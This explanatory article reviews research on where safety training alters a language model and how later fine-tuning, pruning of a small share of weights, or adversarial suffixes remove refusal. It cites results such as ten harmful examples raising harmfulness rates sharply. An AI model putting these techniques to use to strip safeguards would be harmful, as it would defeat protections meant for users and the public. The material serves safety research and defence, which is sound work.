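# Where safety training changes a language model and where later fine-tuning can undo it

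## Safety training, its reversal, and five meanings of "where"

Safety training teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests. It comes after the model has learned to predict text from a very large collection of documents, usually alongside training to follow instructions. Customers and hobbyists often train the finished model further, for example on medical questions or a company's support tickets. This later fine-tuning can weaken or remove the refusal, sometimes unintentionally. Researchers have tried to explain this fragility by looking for where in the model refusal is located. They have variously identified certain layers, small sets of weights, and single directions. These answers do not always agree, partly because the experiments measure different things.

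### Weights, activations and the residual stream

A language model computes with two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Training sets the weights, also called parameters, and they stay the same from one request to the next. A mid-sized open model has about eight billion of them. Activations are the intermediate numbers the model produces while processing a request, so they differ with every request.

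Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model keeps a vector of several thousand numbers for each token. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, thirty-two of them in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. Each layer has two blocks. The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, while the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on one token position at a time, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) sets out. Neither block overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to it, and the running sum is called the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling, *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) writes one layer as two additions:

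x′ = x + attention(x)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can measure how much one block contributed, remove that contribution, or replace the whole vector at one layer with the vector from another run. *Weight Patching* (2026) uses the stream as a shared coordinate system for searching both activations and weights. A direction is a fixed pattern of numbers in this space, and a vector can contain more or less of it. The best-known example is the refusal direction, which is the difference between a model's mean activations on harmful and harmless prompts. Adding it induces refusal, and removing it suppresses refusal.

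After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into probabilities for the next token, picks a token, and repeats the process. A refusal therefore starts as a high probability on words like "I can't".

### How training produces a refusal

Developers use three families of methods, which Lambert (2025) covers in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer supplies requests with the desired answers, and the optimiser adjusts the weights to make each token of those answers more probable. For safety, the requests are harmful and the answers decline them. Preference optimisation uses two answers to the same request, one marked as better, and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the other. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a reward model or other grader scores them, and the optimiser makes high-scoring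 answers more likely.

All three methods specify how the model should answer, but not where it should change. The optimiser changes whichever weights help produce those answers. A trainer can use the same methods to make the model comply instead of refuse, by replacing the refusals with compliant answers.

Subtracting the weights before a stage of training from the weights after it gives the update, written ΔW. A model has hundreds of weight matrices, so an update is hundreds of matrices too, and the usual tool for looking inside one is the singular value decomposition. It rewrites any matrix as a sum of simple terms:

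ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0

The first term multiplies the amount of the input pattern v₁ in the incoming vector by the singular value σ₁, then adds that much of the output pattern u₁ to the result. The other terms work the same way with their own patterns and singular values. The input patterns are all at right angles to one another, as are the output patterns. The rank of the matrix is the number of nonzero singular values. An update with singular values 3 and 0.1 has rank two, but its first term accounts for about 99.9% of its squared size, so for most purposes it is a rank-one change.

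A low-rank update is a weight change built from a few such directions. LoRA, a common method that trains only changes of this kind, is popular because it trains far fewer numbers. A 4,000-by-4,000 matrix holds 16 million numbers, but a rank-one change to it needs only 8,000. A low-rank update can still be large and spread across the model, since a rank-one change can alter every entry in a matrix and a LoRA run can make such changes in every layer. A term with a large singular value may also have little effect on refusal, because it may respond to an input pattern that harmful requests never contain.

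### Counting refusals

The common ways of counting refusals give different numbers. A pattern match searches the answer for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". A judge model is a second language model that labels or scores the answer, usually with the request and some written criteria in view. A safety classifier is a model trained specifically to sort text into safe and unsafe, often by a fixed list of harm categories. The aim is to measure harmful compliance, the share of harmful requests that a model answers, but many papers report an attack success rate, which may use a looser or otherwise different criterion.

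Pattern matching detects a refusal by its wording. The list in *SoK* (2025) includes the word "illegal", so an answer that says something is illegal and then explains it anyway counts as a refusal. Missing real refusals seems to be a more common mistake. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compared a keyword list with human labels on 200 answers from 32 models. When the list flagged a refusal, it was right 93.0% of the time, but it caught only 56.4% of the 94 refusals, mostly because the models had declined in indirect language. A judge model trained for the task agreed with the human consensus about as well as the two annotators agreed with each other.

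Judges also pose a difficulty because someone must write their rules. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts a disclaimer followed by the requested content as compliance, and an on-topic answer without usable specifics as refusal. Both rules are sensible, and a keyword list would tend to label both cases the opposite way.

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compares eight scorers on the same 1,040 answers from two Llama models, all of which one author also labelled by hand. The scorers all agreed on 928 answers. The other 112 included 39 of the 48 answers that the author labelled as successful attacks. Measured success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% depending on the scorer and the model, while the hand labels gave 4.2% for one model and 5.0% for the other. Some of the gap comes from different definitions of harm. OpenAI's moderation tool, for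 example, has no category for misinformation and missed many fake-news answers. Some of it is error, since the same tool also flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs. Some of it comes from the cutoff for success. When one judge scored answers on a five-point scale, counting scores of 3 and above gave a success rate of 4.6%, and counting only the top score gave 1.3%.

All eight scorers still rated a much stronger attack at least 58 points above this weak one. So any reasonable scorer can usually detect a collapse of refusal, but a difference of a few points between two methods may come from the choice of scorer.

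Refusing and being safe are also different outcomes. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) scored 91,090 answers to harmful requests with both a pattern that matches refusal phrases and Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier. The two disagreed on 9,653 answers. In 92% of those cases, the answer contained no refusal phrase but Llama Guard rated it safe. In one set they examined closely, the model had typically restated the request and then remarked that it was illegal or unkind.

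### A few dozen examples

This line of work began with a finding in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models with extensive safety training, Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, on between 10 and 100 harmful requests with compliant answers. They tested the models on 330 other harmful requests, thirty for each of eleven categories drawn from the companies' own usage policies. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 against the policy, and the "harmfulness rate" is the share of answers that scored 5.

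Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses from 1.8% to 88.8%, and Llama-2's from 0.3% to 50.0%. With a hundred examples, the rates were 91.8% and 80.0%. None of the training requests appeared in the test, so the models had not merely memorised the answers. Ten examples with no toxic content, written to instil an obedient persona, had about the same effect.

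Fine-tuning on harmless data did some damage in every case, though less than harmful data did. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned both models on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions and answers. Alpaca raised the harmfulness rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo from 5.5% to 31.8% and that of Llama-2 from 0.3% to 16.1%. Dolly's effect was somewhat smaller. They suggested, but did not test, that the model might be forgetting its safety training or that training for helpfulness might work against harmlessness.

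These figures depend on the judge, GPT-4. It gave the top score to 91.8% of outputs from the GPT-3.5 Turbo model trained on a hundred harmful examples. On the same outputs, a keyword list flagged 90.9%, OpenAI's moderation tool 10.3%, and two toxicity detectors under 3%. The detectors look for abusive or explicit language, which a politely worded fraud scheme doesn't contain. For the model trained on Alpaca, the keyword list flagged 44.6% of outputs, while GPT-4 gave 31.8% the top score, so the size of the harmless-data effect was less certain than its existence.

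Newer models are still vulnerable. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned six open chat models from four families, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on a hundred harmful examples each. Every model refused at least 91% of harmful test requests before the attack, and none refused more than 6% afterwards. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, found that as few as thirteen harmful examples could seriously damage three of the four open models they tested. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, used a hundred harmless Alpaca examples and raised the attack success rate of Llama-3.1-8B from 6.2% to 75.4%. The model's score on a broad knowledge test also fell from 68.6% to 55.0%, so the fine-tuning damaged general ability as well as refusal, though less severely.

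Safety training uses thousands or millions of examples, yet later fine-tuning on a few dozen can undo its most visible effect. One natural guess at why is that safety training changes only a small part of the model, and later fine-tuning happens to change that same part. Testing this guess requires defining "part", which could mean at least five different things.

### Five things "where" can mean

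The *edit footprint* is the set of parameters and directions that safety training changed. To measure it, a researcher subtracts the model's weights before safety training from its weights after, then examines how the difference, ΔW, is distributed across layers and singular directions. Some of this change may affect only tone or formatting, and refusal may also depend on weights that were already useful before safety training and did not change.

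The *safety-critical region* is the set of weights whose removal stops refusal while leaving general ability largely intact. Researchers look for it by pruning, which means setting some weights to zero, and then counting refusals and checking performance on ordinary tasks. This identifies the weights that refusal depends on in the finished model, whichever stage of training produced them. But pruning only tests the effect of setting weights to zero, and fine-tuning can move them to other values.

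The *reversal route* is the set of parameters and directions through which the update from later fine-tuning removes refusal. Subtracting the weights before fine-tuning from the weights after it shows every parameter that changed, but not which changes removed refusal. To find those, the researcher undoes part of the update and checks whether refusal returns, or applies part of it alone and checks whether refusal disappears. The route may depend on the fine-tuning data and on which weights the trainer is allowed to change, so a model can have several routes.

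The *recovery site* is the layer at which restoring the original model's internal state brings refusal back. To find it, experimenters use activation patching. They run the original and fine-tuned models on the same request, copy the original's activations at one layer into the fine-tuned model, and check whether it now refuses. Lee and colleagues do this for the prompt and every generated token, and record the shallowest layer at which the refusal rate reaches half of what patching the last layer achieves. Guo and colleagues also patch the fine-tuned model's state into the original, to test whether the original state at that layer is necessary for refusal as well as sufficient. Both methods change activations but not weights, so a successful patch shows that everything after the patched layer still works when given the original activations, but does not identify which weights stopped the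 fine-tuned model from producing suitable activations itself.

Finally, a region is a *defensible site* if protecting it preserves refusal when the rest of the model is fine-tuned. To test this, researchers freeze the region, repeat the harmful fine-tuning on the rest of the model, and count refusals again. Of the five tests, only this one checks whether fine-tuning can still remove refusal by changing other parts of the model. Results from the other four can at best suggest what to freeze.

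### A model with three weights

A toy model small enough to check by hand shows how far apart the five can be. Let h be 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one. An early layer multiplies h by a weight a, which gives an internal signal a·h for "this is harmful". A later layer multiplies that signal by b, which sets how strongly it pushes towards refusal. The model refuses when

b·a·h − t > 0

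where t is a threshold. Before safety training, a = 1, b = 0.2 and t = 1, so a harmful request scores 0.2 − 1 = −0.8 and the model answers it. The signal for harm is already there; the model just makes little use of it. Safety training raises b to 2. The score becomes 2 − 1 = 1, and the model refuses. Harmless requests score −1 before and after.

Later fine-tuning can now bring the score down to 0, where refusal stops, by changing any one of the three weights:

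| Change | Signal a·h | Signal b·a·h | Score | Restoring which original signal brings refusal back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower b from 2 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | b·a·h only |
| Lower a from 1 to 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | either |
| Raise t from 1 to 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | neither |

The edit footprint consists only of b. Of the three changes, only the one in the top row partly reverses the training, going just over halfway back. Anyone who located refusal by its edit footprint and then monitored b would miss the other two changes.

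The safety-critical region is different again. Setting a or b to zero gives a score of −1 and ends refusal, so a belongs to the region even though safety training never changed it. The exception is if other abilities also rely on a·h, because removing a would then do too much damage for it to qualify. Setting t to zero raises the score to 2, and the model still refuses. A pruning study would therefore conclude that t plays no role in refusal, even though raising t removes refusal.

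The recovery site depends on which parameter fine-tuning changed. If a fell, restoring the early signal is enough. If b fell, the early signal is still correct, so only restoring the later signal helps. If t rose, both signals still have their original values, and patching them does nothing because the change is in the final comparison. The only defensible site in this model is the whole model. Freezing b leaves a and t free to change, and freezing the whole safety-critical region of a and b still leaves t.

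The table also helps clarify what it means for a model to "still know" that a request is harmful. Changing b or t leaves the signal a·h intact, while changing a halves it but keeps it above the harmless value of zero. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found something similar in real models. They fine-tuned eight chat models on harmless data to make 138 versions, and harmful compliance rose by at least ten percentage points in 84 of them. They tested each version with a frozen probe, a linear classifier fitted on the original model's activations and applied unchanged to the fine-tuned model's. At the last token of the request, the probe separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 versions. It was less accurate on requests from unfamiliar sources, where it had already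 been weaker before fine-tuning. In terms of the toy model, this result is evidence against a large fall in a as the usual cause of the rise in compliance. The cause could still be a lower b or a higher t, because both leave the signal unchanged.

Gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its influence on the score. In the safety-trained toy, changing a by one unit changes the score by 2 points, while changing b or t by one unit changes it by 1. A single step down the gradient brings the score to zero at about a = 0.65, b = 1.82 and t = 1.18. All three weights move, but a, which safety training left alone, moves most, and b loses only about a tenth of what it gained in safety training. This happens because safety training raised b from 0.2 to 2, which made refusal ten times as sensitive to a. A real network has billions of weights and many parallel paths, so the arithmetic will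 not carry over, but training can still make refusal depend more heavily on weights that it never changed.

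## What safety training changes in the weights

In the toy model, safety training changed one weight out of three, and subtracting the old weights from the new ones was enough to find it. The same subtraction works on any real model whose developer has released the weights from before and after a stage of training. It produces billions of small differences, which researchers usually summarize as the number of weights that changed, the rank of the change, or its overall size. People have read all three as signs of how deeply post-training alters a model, but they are easy to misread.

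### How many weights change

The best-known count of changed weights comes from Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*. They compared ten released models that had gone through preference optimisation or reinforcement learning with the checkpoints they started from. They counted a weight as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 0.00001. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of each model's weights were unchanged, compared with only 6% to 15% after supervised fine-tuning in the three models they checked.

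Five of their runs appear below, with the share of weights that were unchanged at the usual tolerance and at a tolerance a thousand times stricter. DPO and KTO are preference optimisation methods, and GRPO and PPO are reinforcement learning algorithms.

| Model | Method | Trained mainly for | Unchanged, within 0.00001 | Unchanged, stricter tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | DPO | general preferences | 81.4% | 76.0% |
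| Tulu 3 70B | DPO | general preferences | 95.2% | 87.6% |
| Eurus 7B | KTO | reasoning | 96.0% | 71.8% |
| DeepSeek Math 7B | GRPO | mathematics | 68.5% | 68.1% |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | PPO | mathematics | 80.8% | 52.5% |

In the two models that Mukherjee and colleagues analysed by layer, the changed weights were spread about evenly across nearly every layer and every kind of matrix within a layer. Only the layer-normalisation parameters, which rescale the vector before each block, hardly changed.

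They also tested whether training only the changed weights was enough. They went back to the starting checkpoint and trained again on the same data with all other weights frozen, for DPO and for PRIME, a reinforcement learning method. The restricted models scored slightly higher on average than the fully trained ones, 41.9 against 40.3 for DPO and 72.2 against 69.8 for PRIME. The two versions also agreed, within the usual tolerance, on 94.0% of their weights for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME, though much of that agreement is automatic because the frozen weights had hardly moved in the full run either. The test shows that training these weights was sufficient, but without a comparison run it doesn't show whether they work better than a random subset of the same size.

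When Mukherjee and colleagues repeated a DPO run with a different random seed, about 60% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with the 37% expected by chance. This suggests that the random seed does not fully determine which weights change.

Whether training changes most of a model's weights or only a few seems to depend more on the training data than on the choice between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. DPO on answers unlike the model's own left only about 7% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning on the model's own answers, filtered for correctness, left 91% unchanged. If this holds for safety training, teaching refusal with answers written by people would change most of the weights, while using the model's own refusals would change few, even if the two models ended up refusing the same requests.

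### What 16-bit storage hides

Developers usually release weights in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which keeps about eight significant binary digits. Near a weight of size |w|, neighbouring values are roughly |w|/128 apart, so a change smaller than about |w|/256 is lost to rounding. For a weight of 0.02, the next value up is about 0.00012 away, so the stored weight changes only once the total change passes 0.00006. If training moves the weight by 0.000003 per step, it takes about twenty steps in the same direction to change the stored copy.

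Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, measured how many weights changed at each step in five models during reinforcement learning on mathematics. About 99% of the weights had a nonzero gradient at each step, so the optimiser was computing updates for them, yet about 99% of the 16-bit weights stayed the same from one step to the next. Training software typically also keeps a more precise 32-bit copy of the weights, where small updates accumulate until some are large enough to change the 16-bit values.

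The fixed tolerance also distorts the count by missing some changes to small weights. For weights larger than about 0.002, neighbouring 16-bit values are more than 0.00001 apart, so the tolerance makes no difference. For smaller weights, a real stored change can be smaller than the tolerance and count as no change, which is why the figure for Eurus falls from 96.0% to 71.8% under the stricter tolerance.

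Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, counted the unchanged weights again, using a test scaled to the size of each weight. On a partly different and newer set of models, reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged, and supervised fine-tuning left 0.6% to 18.8%. The gap between the methods remained, but the low end for reinforcement learning was about half what Mukherjee and colleagues had reported. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, so that individual steps were too big to be rounded away, most of the sparsity disappeared. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, instead avoided the rounding by repeating their reinforcement learning in 32-bit precision. The resulting models performed identically but showed no sparsity.

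The weight changes in the released file are still sparse. A 16-bit model contains only the changes that survived rounding, and those are enough to produce its behaviour. But counting them doesn't show which weights received training updates, and the updates lost to rounding can have large effects. Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, tested a model on 64 logic puzzles before and after reinforcement learning. The 32-bit copy went from 17% correct to 84% after one step, while the 16-bit copy was still at 19% after three.

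### Sparse and low-rank are different things

A count of changed weights says very little about rank. Here are two changes to a 4-by-4 matrix:

```
Diagonal change     All-ones change
   1 0 0 0             1 1 1 1
   0 1 0 0             1 1 1 1
   0 0 1 0             1 1 1 1
   0 0 0 1             1 1 1 1
```

The diagonal change alters 4 of the matrix's 16 entries and has rank 4 because it acts on each of the four inputs separately. Its singular values are 1, 1, 1 and 1. The all-ones change alters all 16 entries but has rank 1 because it adds the sum of the inputs to every output. Its singular values are 4, 0, 0 and 0. The entries of the input (1, −1, 0, 0) sum to zero, so only the diagonal change affects the output.

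LoRA makes changes of the all-ones type, which are dense but low-rank. Mukherjee and colleagues found updates closer to the diagonal type. In the four models whose rank they checked, the updates were sparse and had between 99.2% and 99.8% of the highest possible rank. We learn little from that high rank, because a large matrix with random numbers in a fifth of its entries and zeros elsewhere would almost certainly have full rank too.

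*Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) makes this point more generally. Altaf fine-tuned a small Qwen model on instructions and counted the singular values of the weight update that were at least 1% as large as the largest. The count was 97% of full rank. For the difference between two random initialisations of the same model, which involves no learning, it was 99.6%, so this measure barely distinguishes fine-tuning from noise.

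Another measure, computed from the same singular values, gives a different picture:

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

The earlier example of a rank-two update, with singular values 3 and 0.1, has a stable rank of 1.001. Noise had 4.5 times the stable rank of Altaf's fine-tune. The fine-tune's strongest direction accounted for 4.2% of the update's squared size, compared with 0.6% for noise. So the update had a few strong directions and many weak ones, which together still made up most of its squared size. Thirteen pairs of released models, with up to 8 billion parameters, showed the same general pattern.

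Other kinds of training also produce strong directions, so they are not specific to alignment. On the Qwen model, fine-tuning on Wikipedia or on Python code gave almost the same stable rank as fine-tuning on instructions. Altaf also ran DPO twice, once with real preferences and once with half of them swapped at random so that there was nothing to learn. The first model picked the preferred answer 65% of the time on new examples and the second 51%, but their updates had nearly identical stable ranks, 0.053 and 0.055 as fractions of the maximum. Fine-tuning on text with its words shuffled produced the most concentrated update of all. Altaf also subtracted one released checkpoint of OLMo 2, an open model family, from another that turned out to be unrelated. The difference had a stable rank of 0.077, close to the 0.080 of the real supervised fine-tuning update for that model.

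### The directions reinforcement learning avoids

A weight matrix has strong and weak directions before fine-tuning starts. Zhu and colleagues rebuilt each original matrix using only its largest singular terms and marked the largest entries in the result, which they call principal weights. Reinforcement learning changed principal weights less often than it would have by chance, and more often changed weights that were small to begin with.

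Reinforcement learning barely rotated the strongest singular directions of the weight matrices and left their singular values almost the same. Supervised fine-tuning rotated these directions much further, even in a pair of 14-billion-parameter models with matched mathematics scores. Models trained by preference optimisation to follow instructions resembled the reinforcement learning models.

Their explanation is that reinforcement learning trains on the model's own answers, which keeps each step from changing the output probabilities very much. Such steps should favour directions with low Fisher curvature, where a small change in the weights has little effect on the outputs. Measuring curvature takes too much computation for models like these, so they instead used principal weights as a stand-in for high-curvature directions.

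Rounding complicates the evidence because a small weight needs only a small change to alter its 16-bit value, so any count of changed entries will favour small weights, regardless of any bias in the optimiser. Rounding affects the rotation results less, since they depend on how far the weights moved as well as which ones moved. Zhu and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning with parts of the model frozen. Training only the principal half of the weights gave the worst results. Training only weights that were non-principal or small, about 70% of the total, closely followed the unrestricted run.

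Another experiment rotated the internal coordinates of two layers without altering what the model computed. The overlap between the sets of weights that different runs changed then fell to chance level in those layers and stayed high elsewhere. This links the pattern to the starting weights, but a rotation also changes which individual weights are large, so rounding could still be part of the cause.

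None of these studies isolated safety training. Mukherjee and colleagues compared runs that used general preferences, reasoning or mathematics, and the runs of Zhu and colleagues used mathematics, code, agent tasks and instruction-following. The rounding experiments used mathematics, science questions, tool use, code, puzzles and games. The post-training of a released chat model usually includes some refusal training, but subtracting the base model's weights from the chat model's can't separate the effect of that training from the rest. Applying these findings to safety training therefore means extrapolating from post-training in general.

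### What the changes do

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) was an early study of a behaviour closer to safety. The researchers used DPO to make GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019, less toxic, and then looked for what had changed inside it.

Their analysis treats an MLP block as a long list of paired patterns, each with a key and a value. When the incoming vector matches a key, the block adds the corresponding value to the residual stream. They trained a classifier to recognise toxic text from the model's activations, then collected the 128 values closest in direction to the classifier's weight vector. Several of these mainly promoted insults and obscenities. Subtracting one of them from the model's final state lowered the model's toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.305, so these values contributed to toxic output.

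DPO lowered the score further, to 0.208, but it did not remove the toxic values. Every set of parameters in the model, including those values, still pointed in almost exactly the same direction as before, with a cosine similarity above 0.99. DPO instead made small changes across many layers, which shifted the residual stream so that it matched the toxic keys less strongly. The model could still produce toxic text, and reactivating the values made it do so again.

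This is a useful precedent for refusal but not direct evidence about it, because GPT-2 medium continues text rather than declining requests, and a toxicity score measures the language of the output. Jain, Lubana and colleagues studied safety training itself in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) and argued that it works through specific transformations inside the model, not purely at the level of outputs.

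In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) tested whether different training algorithms produce the same internal changes. They trained three chat models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with six algorithms each. Every run used a version of the same general preference data and made low-rank updates to the attention blocks. They then trained linear classifiers on the models' activations to tell preferred answers from rejected ones.

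The classifiers separated the answers better after training with KTO or GRPO. PPO and SimPO, another preference optimisation method, made little difference. DPO and a related method called ORPO made the answers harder to separate in the Llama and Qwen models. A comparison of features before and after training suggested that DPO mostly rotated them while ORPO weakened them. The results also depended on the model. ORPO strongly suppressed one feature in Llama and Qwen, but the corresponding feature in the third model, SmolLM3, stayed about as active as before.

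These internal differences mostly did not show up in behaviour. On a general chat benchmark, the Llama model scored 6.33 before training and between 6.23 and 6.62 after five of the six algorithms. After the sixth, ORPO, it scored 2.12. That model was badly damaged, so its weakened features may be caused by the damage rather than typical of the algorithm. Sinha and colleagues didn't measure refusal or intervene on the features to see which ones affected the answers. Their results still make it risky to assume that a mechanism found for one algorithm in one model, such as the toxicity result in GPT-2, applies to another.

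### Does a larger change matter more?

The size of a weight change is a poor guide to its importance, because two changes of the same size can have very different effects. Altaf tested this on Qwen3-0.6B. The base model solved 59.5% of the problems in a test of school mathematics, and the released chat model, which is the base model plus the real post-training update, solved 64.5%. When Altaf instead added a random update of the same size, matched matrix by matrix, the score fell to between 4% and 6%. In one version, the random update had the same singular values as the real one, so the two matched on every measure of size and rank and differed only in their directions. The model with that update scored 5.8%.

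Small changes to the weights can also have a large effect on behavior. In OLMo 2 1B, supervised fine-tuning changed the weights by 9.8% of their overall size, while the DPO and reinforcement learning stages that followed each changed them by less than 0.5%. Yet in GPT-2, a DPO update that left every set of parameters almost parallel to its original more than halved the toxicity score.

Shrinking an update doesn't have a predictable effect either. When Altaf scaled down Qwen3-0.6B's whole post-training update by about a quarter, the model's score rose by 3.4 points on the mathematics test and fell by 3.1 points on a set of hard science questions, although a drop that small could be chance.

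To find what predicts forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network to classify images of digits and clothing, fine-tuned it on the digits in many different ways, and measured how much it forgot about the clothing. The total change in the weights accounted for only 34% of the variation in forgetting. Weighting the changes by Fisher curvature raised this to 58%. The best predictor was how far the network's output probabilities moved on the new task, which accounted for 96%. When they repeated the analysis on language models, this measure accounted for 71%.

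The effect of a weight change ΔW on behaviour depends on the inputs and the later layers as well as on ΔW, so size alone is a poor guide to that effect. This is why size poorly predicts whether a model forgets how to classify clothing. Losing refusal is very different from forgetting how to classify clothing, but the same explanation should apply.

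## Which weights refusal depends on

Comparing two checkpoints shows which weights training changed, but a finished model's refusals may also depend on weights that safety training didn't change. Pruning can reveal both kinds. The best-known pruning study of refusal, *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024), used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2-chat.

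### Scoring every weight

Wei and colleagues scored every weight on two sets of examples, one for safety and one for general ability, which they call utility. For safety, they paired harmful requests from AdvBench, a public test set, with refusals that Llama-2-7B-chat had written. For utility, they used the Alpaca instructions and answers, after filtering out anything related to safety.

Their main score, SNIP, comes from earlier research on making networks smaller:

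I(W) = average over examples of |W ⊙ ∇L|

Here L is the loss, which is low when the model gives the example's answer a high probability. The gradient ∇L measures how steeply the loss changes with each weight, and ⊙ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. The absolute value of the product estimates how much the loss would change if a weight were set to zero, so a weight of 0.5 with a slope of −0.2 scores 0.1. The estimate treats each weight separately, although the experiment removes millions of them together. Taking the absolute value hides the direction of the effect, so a weight that suppresses refusal can score as highly as one that produces it.

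The paper also tries Wanda, which scores each weight without gradients by multiplying the weight's size by the overall size of the activations that reach it. The paper calls each weight a "neuron", a word that usually means an MLP unit with thousands of weights.

### Separating refusal from general ability

Removing the weights with the highest safety scores ended refusal, but it also badly damaged the model's general abilities. The 7B model's average accuracy on six tests of reading, science and common sense fell from 0.58 to about 0.35. Guessing would score about 0.375, since three of the tests offer two options and the other three usually offer four. The damage isn't surprising, because a model has to understand a request and write a coherent sentence to refuse it.

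So Wei and colleagues looked for weights that matter for refusals but not for ordinary answers. For single weights, they used a set difference: take the weights with the top safety scores in each row of a matrix, then drop any that also have top utility scores. Here is a row with five weights:

| Weight | Safety score | Utility score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.6 |
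| D | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| E | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The top two weights for safety are A and B, and the top two for utility are A and C, so the method removes only B. It keeps A, the most important weight for refusal, because ordinary answers also depend on it. With different cutoffs, such as the top three for safety and the top one for utility, it would remove B and C. The size of the "region" therefore depends partly on which cutoffs the researcher chooses.

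In the 7B model, about half of the weights in the top 5% for safety were also in the top 5% for utility. The two sets overlapped less in the MLP blocks than in the attention blocks.

The second method, ActSVD, works with directions instead of single weights. It runs the refusals through the model, collects the outputs of one weight matrix, and uses a singular value decomposition to find the strongest output patterns. If U holds those patterns as columns, then Π = UUᵀ is a projection, which keeps the part of an output that lies along them and discards the rest. Doing this for the refusals gives Πˢ, and doing it for the ordinary answers gives Πᵘ. The method then removes

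D = (I − Πᵘ) Πˢ W

and leaves W − D. Reading from right to left, it takes the part of the output along the patterns that refusals use most, then spares whatever lies along the patterns that ordinary answers use most.

Suppose a layer has two outputs, and refusals mainly produce the pattern (1, 1) while ordinary answers mainly produce (1, 0). The method turns a refusal output of (1, 1) into (1, 0), and an ordinary output of (2, 0) into (2, −1). It always leaves the part along the ordinary pattern unchanged, but it can still have side effects when the two patterns overlap.

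### What happened to Llama-2-chat

Wei and colleagues tested the altered models on a hundred new harmful requests and counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no refusal phrase. They made the requests plainly, with an adversarial suffix (a string of text optimised to defeat refusal), and with altered sampling, where one success in five tries was enough. Only the plain test included the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's request. A selection of their results:

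| Model | Removed | Plain requests | Adversarial suffix | Altered sampling | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.86% of weights | 6% | 97% | 89% | 0.58 |
| 7B | 2.41% of weights | 92% | 97% | 95% | 0.51 |
| 7B | up to 6 of 4,096 ranks | 71% | 97% | 92% | 0.58 |
| 13B | 0.72% of weights | 18% | 91% | 87% | 0.60 |
| 13B | 1.72% of weights | 96% | 98% | 92% | 0.54 |
| 13B | up to 120 of 5,120 ranks | 41% | 97% | 91% | 0.61 |

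Removing under 1% of the weights left most plain refusals in place but made them much easier to break, even in the 13B model, which had originally resisted every suffix. Removing about 2% ended most plain refusals too, but lowered the 7B model's accuracy from 0.58 to 0.51. That drop is about a third of the model's margin over guessing, so "largely intact" is a generous description of its general ability. The rank method avoided this drop in the 7B model, but in the 13B model it either left most plain refusals in place or lowered accuracy to 0.52.

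The success rates may also be somewhat too high, because a garbled answer contains no refusal phrase and so counts as a successful attack.

Wei and colleagues compared their methods with probing. They trained a linear classifier on the output of each attention head, one of the parallel units in an attention block, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The classifiers were more than 95% accurate for about half of the 7B model's 1,024 heads, and 78% accurate for the worst head. But removing the heads with the most accurate classifiers weakened refusal less than removing the weights selected by the set difference, when both left the model equally accurate. Information about harm is available almost everywhere in the model, so finding it in a particular head is little evidence that refusal depends on that head.

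Karamat and Chamon (2026), in *How Fragile Is On-Device Language Model Safety?*, repeated the approach on the 7B model with a Wanda-style score. Removing 2.95% of the weights gave a 91% success rate on plain requests and lowered accuracy on a small set of benchmarks from 52.2% to 47.1%. Most of the effect came from the MLP blocks. Removing 0.19% of the model's weights (about 13 million), all from the matrices that write each MLP block's result into the residual stream, gave a 53% success rate and left accuracy at 51.6%. Karamat and Chamon have not yet compared this with removing random or large weights from the same matrices, so it isn't clear how much of the effect is due to their choice of weights.

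### Layers, neurons and heads

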